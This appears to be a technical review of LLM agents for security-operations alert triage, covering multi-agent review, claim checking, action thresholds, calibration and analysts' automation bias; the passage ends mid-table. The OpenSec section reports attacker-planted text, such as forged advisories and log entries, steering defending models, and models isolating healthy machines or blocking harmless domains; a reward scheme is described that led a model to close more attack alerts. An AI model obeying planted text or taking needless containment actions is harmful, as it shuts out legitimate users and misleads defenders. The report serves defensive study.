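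4. The Judge weighs the proposal and the objection against the evidence. It either decides the case or names what is missing and sends the Strategist back to search, for at most three rounds.

The fixed proposal gives the Adversary something specific to challenge. The designers hoped that withholding the Strategist's reasoning would stop the Adversary from adopting the same view of the case.

When the Strategist mistook the seven mail logins for an attack, for example, the Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the internal network. A mail program that keeps reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge agreed that the ledger contained no concrete evidence of an attack. It also found that the retrieved history covered the account well enough to close the alert, which was in fact harmless.

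No agent retrieved a new record between the wrong proposal and the correct verdict. The improvement came from a second reading in a separate context, so rereading can help. But nobody confirmed the harmless explanation, and an intruder who already had the password and controlled an internal computer could also have logged in seven times without a failure.

On the 1,247 alerts, AIDA reached an F1 score of 0.958 and a false-negative rate of 3.1%, while sending 18.4% of alerts to analysts. Each alert took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about $0.109 in GPT-4.1 fees. At 10,000 alerts a day, AIDA would cost roughly $1,090 a day, compared with $160 for the cheapest of the five common designs.

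AIDA missed only seven attack-related alerts, but four of them were among the five that weren't website scans. It missed three of the 220 website scans, all three service scans, and one of the two alerts in which the intruder gained higher privileges on a machine. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable rate, but a SOC shouldn't assume that the overall miss rate of 3.1% applies to those rarer kinds of attack.

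### Requiring more evidence to dismiss

AIDA's instructions require the Judge to have concrete evidence of malicious activity before it escalates an alert. To dismiss one, the Judge needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. A search that returns no results is not enough by itself to justify dismissal.

These rules changed how AIDA searched. It averaged 4.79 searches before a dismissal and 2.27 before an escalation. The averages were 2.78 and 1.93 when counting only searches that returned records. AIDA always retrieved at least one record before reaching a verdict on an attack alert.

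The Judge's prompt also allows a dismissal that doesn't meet the strict requirement if the alert's own text shows no sign of attack tools, scanning or abnormal behaviour. This works well for website scans, because their alerts often include the scanning tool's name. It offers little protection when an intruder uses a stolen password or a normal administrator command, since the alert can look ordinary.

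A SOC could close this gap by setting separate requirements for each type of alert. Before dismissing an unusual login, for example, the system might have to check the device's history and what the account did next. Tsegai and colleagues didn't test such rules, but they suggest giving the Executor access to account roles, approved maintenance and change records, which could supply the positive evidence that a dismissal needs.

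### Where AIDA's improvement comes from

The debate between the agents cut the number of false alarms from 43 to 12. The Judge reversed 31 of the Strategist's proposals, and every reversal corrected a false alarm. The debate corrected none of the seven missed attacks, so the drop in missed attacks had another cause. In all seven cases, the Adversary rated the strength of its own objection at 0.2 or lower, so it practically agreed with the mistake.

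The Strategist closely resembles ReAct, which missed 116 attacks with the same model, tools and limit of five searches. The most obvious difference is the Strategist's prompt, which describes dismissal as the more serious decision and already contains strict rules for it. The prompt also tells the agent to try other search terms after an empty result and to look for signs of attack in the alert itself. The prompt probably explains much of the improvement, but no experiment separates its effect from that of the tidier search results.

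The researchers adjusted AIDA's instructions on 170 other alerts from the same four days of activity, so the instructions may suit this attack better than others. In a second test on different activity, including password cracking and data theft, AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and raised two false alarms on 317 harmless ones. That's encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 25%. In the missed case, all three reasoning agents accepted the same incomplete search result.

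The researchers also removed agents one at a time on a subset of 300 alerts, 54 of them attack-related. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Version | Missed attacks | False alarms | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist alone | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary, who decides | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
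| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone did nearly as well as the full system while using less than a fifth of the tokens. Only the drop after removing the Judge was statistically significant. The Adversary's separate contribution and the full system's lead over the Strategist alone were not. Without the Adversary, the system missed two fewer attacks but raised three more false alarms, which many security teams would consider a good trade if a larger test found the same result.

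F1 understates how useful the review would be in a real SOC, where harmless alerts are far more common. At the error rates from the full test, a stream with 9,950 harmless alerts a day would produce about 420 false alarms before the review and 120 after it. Saving 300 investigations a day would easily justify the extra model fees. Since the Judge reversed only escalations, running the Adversary and the Judge on proposed escalations alone would have produced the same verdicts in this test. Dismissals would then have no independent check, but the review didn't correct any of them in the test.

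AIDA's design lets the Judge order another round of searches during review, which could bring in new evidence and catch wrong dismissals. With GPT-4.1, the Judge never ordered one in 1,247 cases, so this feature contributed nothing to the main result.

#### How much depends on the model

The full system's results on the same 300 alerts varied widely across five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

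| Model | Missed attacks | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 | 0.952 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 | 0.777 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 | 0.717 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 | 0.098 |

The small Qwen model matched GPT-4.1, while a model more than ten times its size missed 21 attacks. Further rounds helped GPT-OSS, correcting seven wrong proposals without making any correct ones wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 wrong proposals but made 33 correct ones wrong.

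### Comparing each claim with the stored records

Some checks don't need a language model. An ordinary program can at least test whether the records cited in a summary exist. *From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) applied this test to 437 statements in AI-written summaries of malware samples. The program dropped the 12.1% that cited a nonexistent record and marked the 60.2% with no citation as unsupported. The remaining 27.7% cited a real record, but the program didn't establish that the record supported the statement.

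Programs can also compare the values in a conclusion with the records. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes a design for money-laundering alerts that returns specific errors to the model to correct, such as a total that conflicts with a certain record. The model must also list supporting evidence separately from contradictory or missing evidence. A SOC could use the same format so that reviewers see the gaps instead of having to infer them from a smooth summary.

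Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, built a similar check into a system that writes incident reports. It splits the report into single claims, matches them with the available evidence and calculates

faithfulness = supported claims ÷ all claims

If the score is below 0.8, the model rewrites the report. With LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, the average score was 0.92, compared with 0.68 when the same model received the evidence with no special structure or rules. Without the final check, the system still scored 0.86, so most of the gain came from organising the evidence and instructing the model to use only that evidence.

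These scores measure accuracy only roughly. A fixed template that copies the evidence into ready-made sentences scored just 0.72, although only 5.2% of its output was classed as invented events, slightly less than DeepFaith's 6.1%. The matching may therefore reject some claims that the evidence supports.

An average is also the wrong test for closing a case. In the example by Phan and colleagues, a report passes with a score of 0.83. A report with five supported claims and one unsupported claim would get the same score. If the unsupported claim is "no data left the server", the dismissal may depend on it. A SOC should require support for every claim that the verdict relies on. If the check removes such a claim, the system should also reconsider the verdict, because rewriting the report without doing so makes a weak case look stronger.

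#### True claims without support

An unverified claim can be true, which makes the lack of verification hard to notice. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* with logs from agents working in a simulated bank. When an agent made a transfer, it noted its source under a short label such as "in-3", and a separate table showed which record each label meant. The researchers asked two models which record the agent had cited, with and without that table.

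In 28 of the 64 cases, nobody could establish the answer without the table. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave a definite answer in 26 of them, and 22 of those answers were correct guesses. GPT-5.6 Luna gave 21 unsupported answers, 12 of them correct. In 11 cases, both models gave the same correct but unsupported answer, so their agreement did not show that either had verified it. A test that checks only whether answers are correct would have counted the correct guesses as successes.

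A simple program was right in all 64 cases, because it gave no answer when the table was missing. The researchers had derived the correct answers with matching rules similar to the program's, so the perfect score mostly shows that this question doesn't need a language model. Even with the table, the two models made between 12 and 16 errors in 64 cases. A SOC should therefore store the link between each citation and its record, and use a program to follow it.

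Longer reports contain many claims that need checking in this way. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models write reports on two phones and split the six reports into 612 claims. The evidence did not support 163 of these but contradicted only four, so a check that looks only for contradictions would miss nearly all the unsupported claims. The figure of 163 is somewhat inflated, because 38 of those claims came from a phone for which the researchers had deliberately authorised no findings.

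For the other phone, all three models reported all 27 facts the researchers expected, but the share of valid citations was 89% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 77% for a Qwen3 model and 0% for Llama 3.1 8B. A report can therefore be complete but impossible to check. People also find it difficult to decide what counts as support. The original and repeat assessments agreed on only 494 of the 612 claims.

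### Accurate claims and wrong verdicts

Even a perfect match between claims and records doesn't make the conclusion right. The wrong proposal in the mail-login case would have passed most of a claim check:

| Question | Answer for the proposal that the logins were an attack |
|---|---|
| Do the cited records exist? | Yes, the ledger contains seven logins |
| Do they contain the stated values? | Yes, the account, address and times are correct |
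| Do they support the interpretation? | Only weakly, since a mail program would produce the same pattern |
| Does the verdict follow from the evidence? | No, nothing in the ledger shows an attack |

A program can answer the upper two questions, but it would have passed both the wrong proposal and the Judge's correct verdict, because both report the same seven logins accurately. The lower two questions require judgement, and often a record that nobody has retrieved yet. For example, the mail program's normal behaviour on previous days would be much better evidence than another reading of the same three minutes.

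Sometimes the records don't contain the information needed to check a conclusion. *LODESTONE* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a program writing to a file named Address.txt, but not what it wrote. A report that calls the content a Bitcoin address therefore needs another source. Das and colleagues similarly warn that files, timestamps and identifiers don't by themselves establish who used a device or what they intended.

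*LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which presents a method for grading SOC reports, includes a critique of one that called an alert a false positive partly because the affected product was "not in use". The report gave no details of the systems involved and didn't explain the unusual traffic that triggered the alert. Dismissals often depend on claims like "not in use", so a check before closure should require an inventory record that covers the right machine and date, as well as an explanation of the traffic.

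#### Checking the searches as well as the answer

A reviewer is more likely to notice missing evidence if it can see how the agent searched. The messaging company Slack uses such a reviewer in its own security investigations. *Streamlining Security Investigations with Agents* describes how Slack's engineers first told a single agent to question its evidence, with mixed success. The agent behaved more predictably when they made this a separate task with a fixed output format. Specialist agents now produce findings, and a Critic that runs on a stronger model reviews them.

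The Critic can open the query and result of every search that a finding cites. In one case, a specialist had judged that a password or similar credential was handled securely, but the Critic noticed that it was visible in a program's command line. The team passed the problem to the service's owners. This example is useful evidence that a separate reviewer can find something the investigator overlooked, because AIDA's Judge never corrected a wrong dismissal in the main test.

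Slack's *Managing context in long-run agentic applications* reports the Critic's scores for 170,000 findings. The Critic rated 25.8% below "plausible", including 15.4% rated as having no evidence or misinterpreting it. Slack acknowledges that such scores may give false assurance, because a model produces them too. Only a comparison with human reviewers would show how often the Critic's ratings were correct.

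The Critic then builds a timeline from the credible findings and removes those that don't fit. Slack expects this to filter out invented findings, since a finding is kept only if it agrees with the rest of the evidence. But the same rule could remove the one genuine record that contradicts a harmless explanation. The system should therefore show rejected findings, with the reason for each rejection, before a case is dismissed.

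Access to the searches also helps the Critic judge how much weight to give the specialists' agreement. In an alert about a kernel module (code loaded into the core of an operating system), all four specialists correctly concluded that the activity was harmless. The Critic still noted that one agent had missed relevant events because it used the wrong field name and searched the wrong path. A majority vote would have given that agent's verdict the same weight as the others.

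## Deciding when to close, escalate or contain

Once a verdict has passed its checks, what the system may do next depends on both the verdict and the harm each possible mistake would cause. If there is a 30% chance that an intruder controls a laptop, an analyst should certainly look at the alert, but cutting the laptop off from the network during its owner's working day is much harder to justify.

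### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that an alert reflects an attack, C_false the cost of a needless action and C_miss the cost of failing to act against a real attack. On average, acting costs (1 − p) × C_false and not acting costs p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If isolating a healthy server does three times as much harm as leaving a compromised one connected, the threshold for isolating a server is a probability of compromise of 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75.

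C_miss, the harm from failing to contain an attack, is easy to overstate. If the alert goes to an analyst anyway, C_miss includes only the damage the intruder does before the analyst responds. That damage may be small at 11 a.m. but large at 3 a.m., so the threshold for the same action can be lower at night.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026) apply the formula to escalation in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*. They assume that a missed attack costs ten times as much as a needless escalation, which gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 11, or about 9%. That ratio is too low for most SOCs. In the example stream of 10,000 alerts a day, only 0.5% reflect attacks, so a SOC using this threshold would close an average alert unread. Reading it is worthwhile only if a missed attack costs at least 199 times as much as a needless escalation. At 75 minutes per investigation, 199 needless escalations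 take about 250 working hours, and a serious intrusion easily costs more than that.

A threshold can also enter a system without anyone choosing it. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) trained a small model to triage alerts from a simulated company. The model received +1 for closing a false alarm, −1 for closing an attack, +0.5 for sending an attack to review and 0 for sending a false alarm to review. If an alert had probability p of being an attack, the average reward was 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to review, so closing had the higher average reward whenever p was below 0.4.

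The model closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had never seen before this training, and between 43% and 86% after it, depending on the run. Canale suggests that the reward may explain the increase. A fivefold penalty for closing an attack, which lowers the break-even point to about 15%, helped in one run and made no real difference in another.

### Why a stated confidence needs testing

The formula requires the real probability of an attack, but a language model provides only a number that it has written. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right at that confidence. To measure it, a SOC can take past cases with known outcomes, group them by stated confidence and count. This invented example covers 200 cases that a system called attacks:

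| Average stated confidence | Cases | Real attacks | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 60 | 33 | 55% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 60 | 60% |

With a threshold of 0.75, the system acts in the 160 cases in the lower two rows, although the real probability is below the threshold in both. In the 0.95 group, the average loss per case is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for acting and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for waiting. The system picks the option with twice the loss because it uses its estimate of 0.95 instead of the real probability of 0.6.

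*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) uses three common summaries of such a table:

- Expected calibration error is the average distance between stated confidence and the share right, weighted by group size. Here it is 0.27.
- The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus the overall share right. It is also 0.27 here, and it would be negative for a system that was too cautious.
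- The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Here it is 0.33, and lower is better.

The confidence figures in the example have a worse Brier score than the 0.25 a system would get by always writing 0.5. That study looked at code written by language models, and code with a confidence of 0.8 or more was secure far less than 80% of the time.

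For alert triage, Canale measured Brier scores of 0.25 for Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and 0.18 for the newer Gemini 4. Flash-lite's confidence scored no better than a constant 0.5 would have. The small models that Canale trained gave a confidence of 0.9 on every answer because every training example had used that figure. A rule that closes alerts only at 0.9 or above therefore blocked none of their dismissals.

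Tsegai and colleagues tell AIDA's Judge to base its confidence on how well the evidence supports the verdict, not on how persuasive the arguments were. The instruction is sensible, but it doesn't replace checking past cases, which is the only way to learn whether verdicts given a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time.

If verdicts with higher stated confidence are correct more often, a SOC can adjust the scale. In the example, it would treat a stated 0.95 as 0.60. Chowdhury and Tanvir do this by fitting a curve to past outcomes, though their models were simple classifiers. Adjustment doesn't help if a model always states the same number. It is also imprecise for small groups, since 60 correct verdicts out of 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 50% to 70%.

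A well-calibrated system can lose its calibration when the share of alerts that are attacks changes. Suppose a system is calibrated on a test where 18% of alerts are attacks, and it gives one alert a 75% probability of being an attack. The evidence has raised the odds from 0.22 to 3, a factor of about 13.7. In a stream where 0.5% of alerts are attacks, the same evidence gives a probability of about 6%. The past cases used for calibration should therefore come from the SOC's own alerts, in their usual proportions.

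### Calculating the probability outside the model

*HESP* (Liu and Wang, 2026) leaves this calculation to an ordinary program called a controller. The controller keeps a list of possible causes for an alert and updates their probabilities with Bayes' theorem after each search. The update depends on how often each search gives each result under each cause, which a script measures beforehand by running the searches on cases with known causes.

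One of their alerts reports a spike in failed logins and web errors. Nine possible causes start at 11.1% each. Two searches find nothing unusual, which leaves three causes at 32.7% each. A third search finds an administration page open to the network without a password, which raises the probability of that cause to 96.6%. The controller accepts a verdict only if its cause has reached 80% and a current record supports it.

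Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, reached a correct verdict with decisive evidence in 12.5% of cases when it chose its own searches and in every case when it worked with the controller. When the small models estimated the probabilities themselves, the rate was 7% to 38%. The controller completed 92% of cases without any language model, so most of the performance came from the counted probability tables.

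Those tables came from the same simulated web service as the test cases, which covered only eight causes. A real SOC would have to build its tables from resolved cases, and its list of causes would never be complete. The SOC would also have to replace the equal starting probabilities, because routine errors are far more common than attacks. In Liu and Wang's design, all verdicts go to an analyst and the agent never contains anything. If such a system closed alerts by itself, a limit of 80% would allow dismissals with up to a 20% chance of attack.

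### Uncertain verdicts

A system can also abstain by returning "uncertain" and passing the case to a person. This prevents some missed attacks, but it saves little work if the system also returns "uncertain" for most harmless cases. In the Oslo experiment, the models left 43% of the quiet runs uncertain. At that rate, the SOC with 9,950 harmless alerts a day would send about 4,300 of them to analysts. A test of abstention should therefore report both how many cases the system decided and how often those decisions were wrong.

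The range of probabilities treated as uncertain should surround the threshold in use. Chowdhury and Tanvir escalate any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, even if it falls below their threshold. But their threshold is 9%, so all these alerts are already above it and the rule never changes a decision. A range around that threshold could run from 5% to 15%, for example.

If a verdict is uncertain only because a record is missing, the system can try one more lookup before it involves an analyst. But if the system holds off on containment, the attack continues while it waits.

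### OpenSec: models with the power to contain

OpenSec, a simulation released in January 2026, tests what models do when they can contain an attack themselves. Its leaderboard, *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), ranks them by how often they gathered evidence before acting.

In each OpenSec incident, an attacker starts with a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches data and tries to steal it. A second model plays the attacker within fixed rules. The defending model has 15 steps, in which it can search logs and read emails and alerts. It can also isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. OpenSec scores the model's actions and ignores the claims in its report.

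Each model faced 40 incidents. The results from February 2026 were:

| Model | Incidents with any containment | Incidents with a needless action | Average step of first action | Actions after trusted evidence on the target | Needless actions per correct one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 9.8 | 72.2% | 0.39 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 7.8 | 62.6% | 0.79 |
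| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 9.0 | 54.2% | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 42.9% | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 10.6 | 39.2% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 37.5% | 0.45 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 4.3 | 35.2% | 0.21 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 10.6 | 26.7% | 0.69 |

Whenever the models acted, they identified the real threat, but they usually also acted against something harmless. Their error rates look worse per incident than per action. GPT-5.2 took a needless action in 33 of 40 incidents, but its ratio of 0.45 needless actions to each correct one suggests that roughly two thirds of its actions were correct.

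Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 look the most restrained, mostly because they often took no containment action. Sonnet 4.5 took none in 15 incidents, and the attacker reached the data-theft stage in all of them. It acted in 25 incidents, and 18 of those (72%) included a needless action, compared with 18 of 21 (86%) for Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.2 Codex acted much earlier, and 24 of the 39 incidents where it acted (62%) included a needless action, so waiting longer didn't reliably make the actions more accurate.

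Looking for evidence first didn't guarantee accuracy either. The two models that looked most often, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, also had the most incidents with a needless action. The evidence measure records only whether the model retrieved trusted information about a machine before isolating it, not whether that information implicated the machine.

GPT-5.2 often isolated the machine that the attacker would move to next. OpenSec counts this as needless, although some security teams might see it as a reasonable precaution. GPT-5.2 also blocked harmless domains, such as the company's billing site and personnel portal, which is harder to defend.

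Every incident contained text that the attacker had planted to steer the defender. OpenSec counts an attempt as successful if the model uses something from that text in a tool call, such as a domain that appears nowhere else. Blunt commands succeeded in at most 7.5% of incidents for any model. Forged security advisories and log entries succeeded much more often, from 15% for three of the models to 42.5% for Sonnet 4.6 and 45% for Opus 4.6. Planted text that used several steps or languages succeeded in 0% to 15%. An attacker could use such text to make the SOC's system shut down healthy servers.

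OpenSec doesn't measure calibration in the sense used above, because it scores actions, not stated probabilities. A model may have isolated a healthy machine because it overestimated the chance of an attack, or because it treated isolation as doing little harm. These faults need different remedies. Every incident also involved a real attack, so the results don't show how often the models would contain something after a harmless alert.

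The makers of all eight models have since released newer ones, so the percentages are weak evidence about current products. The settings may also have made the models act more hastily than necessary. The *Calibration Index* notes that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 ran without extended reasoning and that answers were limited to 600 tokens. But Kimi K2.5, which reasoned by default, was among the least accurate when it acted.

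### Limiting what the system may do alone

Canale's simulation is modelled on Google's published infrastructure and includes 26 types of attack. When Gemini 3.1 flash-lite could close any alert it called benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, it closed every alert for 17 of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had detected. A stricter rule, which required a confidence of 0.9 and a risk score below 0.9 from the detection stage, reduced this to 11 attacks but raised false alarms from 2.7 to 7.3 a day.

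The risk score is useful here because the model doesn't produce it. Canale's complete system sends high-risk alerts and rare, severe signals straight to analysts, so 102 of 127 detected attacks reached a person whatever the model concluded. Gemini 4 lost none of the other 25, but it lost four attacks in a second set of simulations.

Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained traces of an attack. In the first set, each of those attacks had another alert that stayed open, which was partly luck. If an attack triggers only one alert, closing that alert could mean missing the attack.

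Canale also tested automatic containment. The system isolated a machine or account if the model called the alert malicious with a confidence of at least 0.8. It closed alerts that the model called benign and sent the rest to a person:

| | A person reviews every alert | Automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained, of 73 | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to containment | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews per day | 76 | 6 |

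The automatic system was faster but contained about half as many attacks, partly because it also let the model close alerts. A SOC could allow automatic containment and still have people review the model's decisions to close alerts.

About 2 of the 16 automatic actions per day were taken against legitimate activity. Raising the required confidence to 0.95 reduced this only to 1.3 of 14 actions per day. The simulation had about 49 attacks a day among 200 people, far more than any real company would see. If attacks were 100 times rarer and nothing else changed, the system would still isolate about two legitimate users a day but would act correctly only about once a week.

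Permissions should therefore depend on how easily someone can reverse an action, and on how much harm remains afterwards. The threshold formula suggests levels like these:

| Action | If it is a mistake | What the system needs to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an owner or search more logs | Nothing to undo | A valid alert |
| Escalate | An analyst loses about an hour | Any suspicious record it can't explain |
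| End a login session | The user logs in again | A record linking that session to the activity |
| Block an outside address for an hour | The block expires | A record of the contact, and a count of who else uses the address |
| Isolate one laptop | Its owner can't work until someone reconnects it | Two independent records, and proof that the laptop held the address at the time of the alert |
| Dismiss an alert | Reopening is easy, but nobody may notice the need | Positive evidence of a harmless cause, and no failed or missing search |
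| Isolate a shared server or disable an account | Services stop, and lost business stays lost | A person's approval |
| Delete an account or wipe a machine | Full recovery may be impossible | A person's approval, after someone has saved the evidence |

Some lookups belong further down the table than they seem to. Uploading a file to a public scanning site, for example, gives outsiders a copy that the company can't take back.

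Time limits can make stronger actions acceptable. If isolation ends after 30 minutes unless an analyst extends it, a needless isolation might do as much harm as a missed attack instead of three times as much, and the threshold for isolating falls from 0.75 to 0.5. A cap on isolations per hour also limits the damage if planted text or a bad update misleads the system on many alerts at once. Approval requests should show the records and any remaining gaps in the evidence next to the verdict, because approval adds little if the person simply accepts the system's conclusion.

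## Human review: what analysts catch and what they accept

A person who approves a system's verdicts adds protection only by noticing the wrong ones, and automation bias makes that less likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines this bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. Researchers divide the resulting errors into errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. A wrong dismissal can lead to either, since an analyst may read the case and accept the verdict, or may never look at the case because the system didn't flag it.

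People can also trust a system too little, usually after many false alarms, as with the warnings about 3CX.

Much of the evidence for automation bias comes from people with little reason to care about the task. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their usual work found a much weaker effect or none.

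*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US military academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. The West Point group had about 60% lower odds of following wrong AI advice, although the data are compatible with a reduction of anywhere from 20% to 80%. Security analysts might therefore resist bad advice better than most people, but in a trial they still accepted a lot of it.

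### Reviewing only escalated alerts

In many SOCs, analysts see only the alerts that the system escalates. They can remove false alarms from that pile, but they can't recover an attack that the system has dismissed. Because reviewers also make mistakes, they lose a few more attacks:

recall after review = recall before review × share of escalated attacks that reviewers confirm

In the example stream of 10,000 alerts a day, the system escalates 45 of the 50 attack-related alerts and 995 harmless ones. Suppose the reviewers confirm 90% of the attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of the harmless alerts. That leaves about 40 real attacks and 50 false alarms. Precision rises from 4.3% to about 45%, but recall falls from 90% to 81%. The five attack-related alerts that the system dismissed stay closed.

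*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) reaches the same result with a mathematical model that also assumes analysts recognise 90% of attacks. In the model, increasing the share of alerts that analysts review from 12% to 100% lowers the whole system's false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but also lowers its detection rate from 97.1% to 88.5%.

Published recall figures usually don't account for attacks that analysts review and wrongly dismiss. Tsegai and colleagues, for example, count an attack as caught once it reaches an analyst. If analysts confirmed 90% of the attacks that reached them, AIDA's recall would fall from 96.9% to about 87%.

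### What 167 analysts did with an agent's verdicts

The obvious remedy is to let people review the dismissals too. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured how well that works with Microsoft's own agent for emails that employees report as suspicious. The 167 participants were professional security analysts from outside Microsoft, divided at random into three groups:

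- The control group (52 analysts) read the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on the main screen and could open a file with its reasons. The emails that the agent called malicious came first.
- The "blind" group (59) had the emails in that same order but saw neither verdicts nor reasons.

Each analyst judged 25 emails, five of them malicious. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and recognising a malicious email earned four times as many points as recognising a harmless one.

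The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails that the trial drew from, so Bono created some. To make a wrong "harmless" verdict, he attached the agent's explanation for a harmless email to a similar malicious one. For example, he paired a fake Microsoft 365 message with the explanation for a real one. Every queue contained one wrong verdict of this kind and one harmless email marked as malicious. The aware group was told in its instructions that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

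| Agent's verdict | What the analysts did | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | Called the email malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | Called the email harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | Called the email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | Called the email harmless | 46% | 17% |

The last row matters most to a SOC. Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone. Each analyst had only one such email, so the percentages represent about 26 misses in one group and 9 in the other. The exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001).

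The aware analysts accepted these verdicts even though the reasons attached to them came from another email. A typical "harmless" explanation in the trial mentions legitimate branding, an unsubscribe option and a lack of suspicious requests, much of which would fit a well-made fake equally well.

Bono concludes that the analysts did not "rubber-stamp" the agent's malicious verdicts, because the two groups differed little in the first and third rows. That conclusion is reasonable for the correct verdicts. For the wrong ones, the observed difference was 6 percentage points, but the true difference could be anywhere from about −13 to +25, so the trial can't rule out a substantial bias there too.

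The rates may also differ for real errors. The agent had recognised all these malicious emails before Bono changed its verdicts, so some were probably easier to recognise than the emails it actually misses. Analysts working alone might miss more than 17% of the emails the agent misses.

#### Speed, and what happens when nobody reads the "harmless" pile

Seeing the verdicts did not make the analysts much faster. The aware group took 50.5 minutes for the whole queue and the control group took 56.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. (The paper labels its times as seconds per email, but they make sense only as minutes for the whole queue.) The aware group spent 53% more time on each malicious email. Bono thinks they shifted their attention sensibly, but these emails also came near the start of the queue, when analysts were still learning the task.

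The large gain appears when analysts skip every email that the agent calls harmless, which is how Microsoft's product normally works. The trial did not test this setup, so Bono calculated the gain by combining the aware group's answers on the emails the agent called malicious with the agent's verdicts on the rest. By this calculation, analysts would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute if the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many if its precision and recall were both 80% and a fifth of the emails were malicious. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from not reading the emails the agent calls harmless.

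With a perfect agent, analysts miss no attacks by skipping that pile, and their recall is 88%, compared with 79% in the control group. With an agent that misses one attack in five, recall falls to 70%. After adjusting for experience, Bono reports that the gap from the control group shrinks to 4 percentage points and is not significant (p = 0.497), but a sample this small could hide a real loss.

His own figures suggest that reading the "harmless" pile would raise the aware analysts' recall from 70% to about 81%, because they still caught 54% of the attacks in it. This is evidence against his argument that reading the pile brings little protection because analysts tend to agree with the agent anyway.

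Whether this is worth the effort depends on the cost of a missed attack. For 1,000 emails that the agent calls harmless, 50 of them malicious, the trial's rates give roughly:

| Who reads the emails | Attacks caught | False alarms | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Analysts who see the verdict | 27 | 130 | 30 hours |
| Analysts who don't see it | 42 | 330 | 40 hours |

Leaving reading time aside, review with the verdict visible is better than no review if a missed attack does more harm than about 5 false alarms. Hiding the verdict is better still if a missed attack does more harm than about 14 false alarms. The trial's points system valued an attack at only four times a harmless email, so an analyst who accepted every "harmless" verdict unread would have scored more on those emails than either group did. Some of what looks like bias was therefore a reasonable response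 to the incentives, though the same behaviour is a mistake in a SOC where a missed intrusion matters far more.

Wrong dismissals are also much rarer in most alert streams. In the example SOC, 5 of 8,960 dismissed alerts are attacks. If the trial's rates applied there, analysts who couldn't see the verdict would catch about one or two more attacks a day and raise nearly 1,900 more false alarms. A SOC can't review all its dismissals this way, so it has to choose which ones to review and sample the rest.

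### How well analysts judge alerts without AI

People often judge an agent against human verdicts, so the quality of those verdicts matters too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts in a European SOC in April 2025. The analysts had 30 minutes for six cases that had occurred there some weeks earlier. They used their normal tools, without AI, and had to decide whether each alarm was real and explain why.

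| Case | Recorded answer | Correct verdicts, of 12 | Sound explanations, of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False alarm | 12 | 8 |
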